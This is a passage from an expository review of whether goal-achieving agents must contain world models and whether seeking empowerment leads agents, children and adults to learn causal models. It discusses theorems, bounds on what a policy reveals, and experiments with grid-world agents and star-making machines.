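Theorem 1 shows that a policy contains enough information to reconstruct the dynamics. Richens and colleagues say the theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses this information to plan, or what the agent "knows" in any deeper sense.

Extracting the information takes the observer a lot of work. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, and each needs its own series of hypothetical goals. The observer needs only the agent's first choice for each goal, so the agent never has to carry any of them out. The observer builds a queryable model from these choices, but the agent may have no way of putting such questions to itself.

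### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below ½. At ½, an agent could toss a coin for every either-or goal, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also proves that the simpler queries about runs of successes and failures are enough for deterministic agents.

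The extension covers agents that observe only part of the state, or none of it. Cifuentes explains that the goals require very little of a blind agent. They have no deadline, so the agent can wander at random until it has tried the move ten times. It only has to make one good decision, at the start, and for that it needs an accurate model of how often the move succeeds.

The goals also refer to the true state, so the agent can achieve one without realising it. If they referred to the agent's observations, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the dynamics. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. Empowerment differs from these goals in both respects, because it counts only what the agent can perceive and usually has a limited horizon. A blind agent has zero empowerment whatever it does, so it has no reason to learn anything.

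*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to perform well only on average. The agent bets on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. If it does well on average, it can rarely choose the wrong side of a bet unless the odds are close to even. But good bets don't always reveal the odds, because an agent should bet that a door will open whether the probability is 60 or 90 per cent. To tell these cases apart, an observer has to let the agent choose between betting on the door and entering lotteries with known odds.

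This approach can also show when an agent needs a memory. Suppose the corridor door has the invisible lock, and the agent finds it locked half the time. After trying the door, the agent has to bet on whether it will open next time. It can win 90 per cent of these bets if it remembers the result, but only half if it doesn't, so an agent that bets well must remember the result. But the proof applies only if the agent's tasks include such bets. As Nayebi writes, "no representation theorem can force an agent to distinguish internal states" that its goals never test.

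### Models that are accurate only in places

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that realistic agents are good at some things and bad at others. They consider deterministic agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal alone. If such an agent is imperfect, for any δ below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, for which it violates the regret bound. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which assumes the agent meets the bound only for goals up to a maximum depth, but that assumption becomes less realistic as the maximum increases.

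Lu and colleagues therefore test the agent on one transition at a time and guarantee an accurate estimate only where the agent does well. In an example with a horizon of 100, their bound on the error is 0.67 per cent, against 5.31 per cent from the earlier theorem. They also prove that when the agent does badly at a goal, a false model can make its behaviour look competent.

Their test works only if someone already knows the true transition probability or has a good estimate of it. It can therefore check what an agent has learned, but it can't reveal dynamics that nobody knows.

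They also ran an experiment in a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. These agents also planned with learned models, so this experiment doesn't show what an agent trained without one would learn either.

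### An agent with skills instead of goals

A skill-learning agent that maximises empowerment receives a skill code instead of a goal, and none of these codes means "succeed at most seven times in ten". The comparison below is an inference from the definitions and proofs, not a published result.

Skills can serve as policies for goals such as "reach this cell", as they did in Strouse and colleagues' grid of four rooms. If the environment is deterministic and the skills cover every reachable outcome, the agent can reach any cell within the skills' range. It can also run skills in succession to visit cells in a particular order.

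An observer could learn some of the dynamics from such a policy. If the one-step skill for reaching the next cell always goes right, going right must lead there. But the observer learns little about actions that no skill uses. If an optimal agent never presses the button, the observer can conclude that pressing it adds no new outcome, but can't tell whether pressing it has the same effect as staying, going left or going right.

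When moves can fail, the policy reveals even less. Suppose each move left or right fails one time in five in one corridor and one time in ten in another. In both, the best one-step skills are to go left, go right and stay. The ideal mixture of these skills is also almost the same, with the two moves together getting 64.6 per cent of the probability in the first corridor and 64.7 per cent in the second, so an observer could hardly use this policy to tell the corridors apart. If the agent accepted composite goals, ten attempts would be enough, because an optimal agent would switch at 8 in the first corridor and at 9 in the second.

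An optimal decoder would differ between the two corridors, but the theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns what the policy alone reveals.

A version of the room with three levers shows that the theorem's conclusion can be false for an agent that maximises empowerment. The first two levers still lead reliably to J and L, while the third leads to J with probability q and otherwise to L. J and L always lead back to the room, so the environment satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

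As long as q is neither 0 nor 1, an agent that maximises one-step empowerment never pulls the third lever. Its optimal policy is therefore the same whether q is 0.01 or 0.99, and no procedure can recover q from that policy. An agent that satisfied the regret bound would have to know q, because a goal could require it to pull the third lever repeatedly. Such goals can also require the agent to know how often the random lamp switches, although that rate does not affect empowerment.

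The theorem would apply to an agent with skills if someone added a component that accepted composite goals and chose skills well enough to satisfy the regret bound. The skills would have to allow every action in every state, and the component would need information on how often each action succeeds. It could calculate this from the decoder and a count of outcomes if the agent had skills for single actions. But the theorem would then apply because the whole system achieves goals well, not because the skills maximise empowerment.

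### How much can a single-purpose policy contain?

A policy that seeks empowered states has a single objective, so an observer can't test it by giving it different goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much one can learn about the environment from such a policy. They consider the goals in the earlier theorem unnatural and study an agent that maximises one ordinary reward. Each state has a fixed reward, and the policy assigns one action to each state.

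Suppose an observer knows nothing about the dynamics and considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. Learning the agent's optimal policy then provides exactly this much information about them:

number of states × log₂(number of actions)

For an environment with 21 states and four actions, this is 42 bits. A full description of its dynamics requires 1,680 independent probabilities, so the policy provides an average of 1/40 of a bit for each.

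This result doesn't directly cover empowerment, because a state's empowerment isn't a fixed reward and changes with the dynamics. But the formula also gives an upper limit for this kind of policy, whatever the objective. The policy is a list of 21 actions, each chosen from four possibilities, so 42 bits are enough to write it down. A deterministic policy that seeks empowered states can therefore be optimal without containing anything close to a full model.

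The limit is higher for a policy that assigns probabilities to its actions or receives a skill code, and it doesn't apply to a critic or a decoder. An agent that accepts composite goals can have a different policy for each of thousands of goals, so its behaviour can contain a full model of the environment.

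## Does seeking empowerment lead an agent to build a better model?

A finished policy that seeks empowered states may contain little information about its environment. But an agent that is still learning has to find out what its actions do, and seeking empowerment might give it a reason to. The psychologist Alison Gopnik made the strongest case for this in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* (2024). She argues that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that increasing its empowerment leads the agent to a more accurate causal model, even if only an implicit one.

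### Causes as things one can change

The argument rests on the interventionist account of causation, which holds that X causes Y if changing X would change Y. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. An agent that tried moving the needle in different ways would soon notice that this didn't affect the weather. If an outcome does vary with the agent's actions, the agent has found both a cause and something it can control.

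Real actions only approximate the interventions that the theory describes. An ideal intervention on X has no cause within the system under study and affects Y only through X. Someone who presses a lift button only when the lift is already arriving breaks the first condition. Gopnik argues that deliberate actions often come close enough.

Gopnik also draws on experiments with infants. In the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, so that kicking made the mobile move. Babies as young as three months learned to kick to move it, and they varied their kicks instead of settling on one that worked. In similar experiments, babies kept acting even when they barely glanced at the result. They smiled when their actions controlled the display, but not when it moved independently. Control itself seems to have been rewarding, and the babies' varied movements were a simple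 kind of experiment.

### Three machines that make stars

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, tested whether older children and adults recognise and prefer this kind of control. In their first study, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched a narrator drop stars into three imaginary machines. Each machine had a small, a medium and a big slot, and turned the star into a new one:

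- The constant machine produced the same size of star from every slot.
- The graded machine produced a small star from the small slot, a medium one from the medium slot and a big one from the big slot.
- The random machine produced all three sizes, with no relation to the slot.

The choice of slot gives 1.58 bits of information about the result in the graded machine and none in the other two. The constant machine always gives the same, predictable result, and the random machine's results vary independently of the slot chosen.

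After 27 demonstrations, the researchers added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked participants to make an extra-small star. The right choice was the new slot on the graded machine. It was picked by 81 per cent of adults and 46 per cent of children, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. When asked to make hats of different sizes, adults chose a suitable slot 87 per cent of the time and children 56 per cent. Many participants also applied the pattern to light bulbs that varied in brightness instead of size.

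Finally, the researchers asked which machine the participants would keep, either to work at making new things or to get more things to play with:

| Group and purpose | Graded | Constant | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, work | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Adults, play | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Children, work | 49% | 31% | 20% |
| Children, play | 31% | 34% | 35% |

The paper gives some of these percentages directly, and the rest follow from its test statistics. (It prints 66.7 per cent for the adults who kept the random machine for work, but the statistics imply 6.67.)

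The second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines. In one, the slot determined a star's size while its brightness varied at random. In the other, the slot determined brightness while size varied at random. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73 per cent of children and 80 per cent of adults chose the one that controlled size. For brighter things, 71 per cent of children and 88 per cent of adults chose the one that controlled brightness. Most participants could therefore ignore a conspicuous difference they could not control.

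These results show that people can recognise control and use it when they have something to make. They are weaker evidence that people want control for its own sake, because anyone who expects to need a particular star has a practical reason to keep the graded machine. The children showed no preference on the play question, which comes closer to testing whether they want control for its own sake.

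The hats and bulbs suggest that participants had learned a general rule rather than just a list of results. But a rule as simple as "bigger slot, bigger thing" would be enough to explain this, so we can't tell whether they had a richer causal model.

The studies also didn't test whether seeking control improves a model. In the first, everyone watched a fixed set of demonstrations. In the second, participants dropped the stars themselves, but they had to put three in each of the six slots, so they could choose only the order. Yiu and colleagues conclude that model-building and the pursuit of empowerment "bootstrap one another". Supporting this conclusion would require an experiment in which people's choices determine what they can learn.

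### An agent that stays with what it knows

An older objection is that empowerment gives an agent no reason to learn. Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010) pointed out that Klyubin and colleagues' method doesn't maximise information gain, and that it assumes the agent already has a good world model or learns one before measuring empowerment.

Information gain is the amount by which an observation, o, is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about its model, M:

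information gain = H(M) − average of H(M | o)

Suppose the corridor agent can stay in a familiar cell or enter one of two side rooms. The first room has four levers and four hatches. The agent knows that each lever always opens the same hatch and that no two levers share a hatch, but it doesn't know which lever opens which. The second room has a window onto a lamp that the agent can't affect. The agent thinks the lamp is equally likely to be on 90% or 10% of the time.

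| Choice | Empowerment, by current beliefs | Information gain from the first try | Empowerment after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the corridor | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Pull a lever | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Watch the lamp | 0 bits | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

The values for the side rooms count only the agent's influence on the hatches and the lamp. The levers currently offer no control because, as far as the agent can tell, each is equally likely to open any hatch. An agent that seeks empowerment by its current beliefs stays in the corridor. An agent that seeks information pulls a lever, and after trying three it can open any hatch it chooses, so it ends up with more control than the agent that seeks empowerment.

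The example supports the first half of Gopnik's thesis, with a qualification. If the agent's knowledge counts as part of its state, learning about the levers raises its empowerment from 0 to 2 bits. If only the environment counts, its empowerment was 2 bits all along, and learning just enabled the agent to use it. Yiu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers usually take the second view, treating empowerment as a feature of the environment's states and leaving out the agent's model. They say that there is still no formal link between causal learning and empowerment.

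"Necessarily" is also too strong, because learning how often the lamp is on makes the agent's model more accurate without giving the agent more control. A better model can even lower the agent's estimate of its empowerment. For example, an agent that mistook the random machine's landing places for the results of its own actions would lower its estimate once it learned that they were random.

The second half of the thesis fails here because the agent considers only the control it already knows about. If it could foresee how its own knowledge would change, it would try the levers. *Exploration via Empowerment Gain* (2021) builds a similar idea into the reward, which encourages an agent to improve its estimate of its own empowerment. By contrast, *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) accepts that empowerment can work well for exploration, but rewards improvements to the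 model instead because improving the model is its aim.

### Curiosity and control on ice

Salge, Glackin and Polani later conjectured that empowerment could drive exploration after all, because an agent must model its environment accurately to control it. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) tested this in three grid worlds where the agent earned a reward only for completing a task. One agent received a bonus for observations that were hard to compress, a sign of novelty. Another received a bonus that approximated empowerment, given when the next observation was easier to predict with knowledge of the agent's action than without it.

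The results were mixed. In a chain of three rooms, the curious agent needed an average of about 330,000 steps to master the task, the empowerment agent 670,000, and an agent without a bonus 6.7 million. In a corridor with a locked door, the empowerment agent was fastest, needing 210,000 steps while the curious agent needed 280,000. In the third world, the differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers measured how quickly the agents solved the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show which learned the better model.

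*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared the two drives without giving the agent a task. The grid contained ordinary floor, slippery ice where the agent couldn't control its direction, and lava that killed it. The agent started in a corner with a narrow exit. It learned a model by counting transitions and used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to compute its one-step empowerment.

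Over 10,000 steps, the agent that sought information gain discovered the most states. It also died often, because it kept trying to predict its movements on the ice and slid into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment never died, but it stayed where it started. This is probably the problem of ignorance that Salge and colleagues described, because the agent's model initially gave every outcome the same probability, whatever the action.

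When the researchers combined the curiosity and empowerment rewards, the agent explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had recognised the ice as uncontrollable. It discovered more states per death than agents with only one of the rewards. Curiosity led the agent to gather observations, and empowerment steered it away from places where gathering more would be of little use.

In a second set of simulations, the agents learned their world models from images, using a system called Dreamer. The empowerment agent now explored its first room but still didn't get through the exit. The researchers also trained agents without a task in four simpler kinds of environment, then gave them a task in similar ones. Curiosity prepared agents better when the environment was predictable, and empowerment did when it was random. Combining information gain with empowerment generally worked at least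 as well as either alone. Mantiuk and colleagues write in a poster that curiosity builds the world model that competence, the drive for control, needs.

*Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that appears to confirm both halves of the thesis. The method alternates between exploring for empowerment and using the new data to improve a causal model, which records how variables affect each other. Cao, Feng and colleagues report that it discovered causal structure more accurately than other causal methods across six environments.

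However, the agent collects its first data under a reward for trying many combinations of states and actions. When it then explores "for empowerment", it maximises the disagreement between two forward models, one restricted to the causal links found so far and one without that restriction. Seeking this disagreement is closer to curiosity than to seeking control. The results show that a loop of this kind can work, but not that it worked because the agent sought control.

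### Control over one's own model

The studies so far take for granted what the agent's model is made of. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, ask how an agent should choose the parts. They adopt a measure called representational empowerment, in which the agent's actions are edits to its own model and the outcomes are the models it could end up with:

R(z) = max over p(U) of I(U; Z_T | z)

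Here z is the agent's current model and a library of reusable parts, U is a sequence of edits, such as adding or removing a part, and Z_T is the result after T edits. Some differences between models don't affect what the agent can do, so in practice the researchers compare models by the goals they let the agent achieve.

They tested the idea on simulated agents that had to discover which properties of some flasks affected which others. At each step, an agent chose how finely to observe the results, and then which property to change. Finer observations distinguished more values but were noisier, and in the main experiment the medium level of detail was the most reliable. The table shows how well the agents recovered the causal links in new tasks. A score of 1 means that an agent found every link and no false ones.

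| How the agent chose the level of detail | How it chose what to change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Representational empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.70 |
| Representational empowerment | Information gain | 0.60 |
| Representational empowerment | At random | 0.51 |
| Information gain | Ordinary empowerment | 0.43 |
| At random | Ordinary empowerment | 0.38 |
| Ordinary empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.12 |

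The first two rows are the best evidence for the second half of Gopnik's thesis. When the level of detail was chosen in the same way, agents that experimented for control learned the causal structure better than agents that experimented for information. But the score for each experiment also counts links that the agent hasn't tested, weighted by how likely they are to exist. This gives the agent a reason to try the unknown levers, which ordinary empowerment computed from current beliefs does not.

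Ordinary empowerment did worse than chance when it also set the level of detail. It nearly always chose the finest level, where there seem to be more outcomes to control, even though the noise made many of them indistinguishable. Representational empowerment failed similarly when the coarse level was the most reliable. It chose the fine level 91 per cent of the time, and its score fell to 0.14.

The researchers also gave the flask task to 70 adults, who chose the medium level on 43 per cent of their moves, the fine level on 38 per cent and the coarse level on 19 per cent. In the main analysis, representational empowerment predicted these choices better than information gain or ordinary empowerment did. That advantage almost disappeared when the researchers varied their assumptions about how participants updated their beliefs.

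In a third experiment, a language model proposed concepts and rules for two kinds of grid game, and the agent chose which to keep by counting the newly achievable goals and subtracting a penalty for each part. It succeeded in 47 and 48 per cent of attempts in new environments, compared with only 3 and 6 per cent for a version that kept every reliable proposal. Being selective clearly helped, but the researchers say the agent's score doesn't estimate representational empowerment in bits. They also didn't compare it with any other selective rule, so another way of choosing useful parts might have worked as well.

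### Causes the agent can only watch

Gopnik's thesis is plausible when an agent can manipulate the causes and values control that it might have but hasn't yet confirmed. Even then, the resulting model may leave out actions that add no new outcomes, such as the third lever in Bastankhah and colleagues' example.

The thesis is much weaker for causes that are out of reach. The moon causes the tides, although nobody can move the moon to check. Gopnik answers that the intervention only has to be conceivable, and that the tides would change if we could move the moon. This works as a definition of causation, but empowerment counts only the actions an agent can actually take, so the moon's effect on the tides adds nothing to anyone's empowerment.

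Young children seem to treat the two kinds of knowledge differently. In an experiment that Gopnik describes, two-year-olds saw a toy car hit a block and a light come on. If a hand had pushed the car, they pushed it into the block themselves to get the light. If the car had moved on its own, they learned to expect the light and looked towards it, but didn't try to make it come on. At around four, children begin to act on regularities like this one, and Gopnik suggests that they can do so because of what they learned earlier from actions.

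Like the door in the corridor, the tide can still matter to an agent that seeks empowerment, for example if its boat floats only at high tide. But the agent's options depend on when the water rises, whatever the cause, so a tide table would be as useful to it as a theory of gravity.
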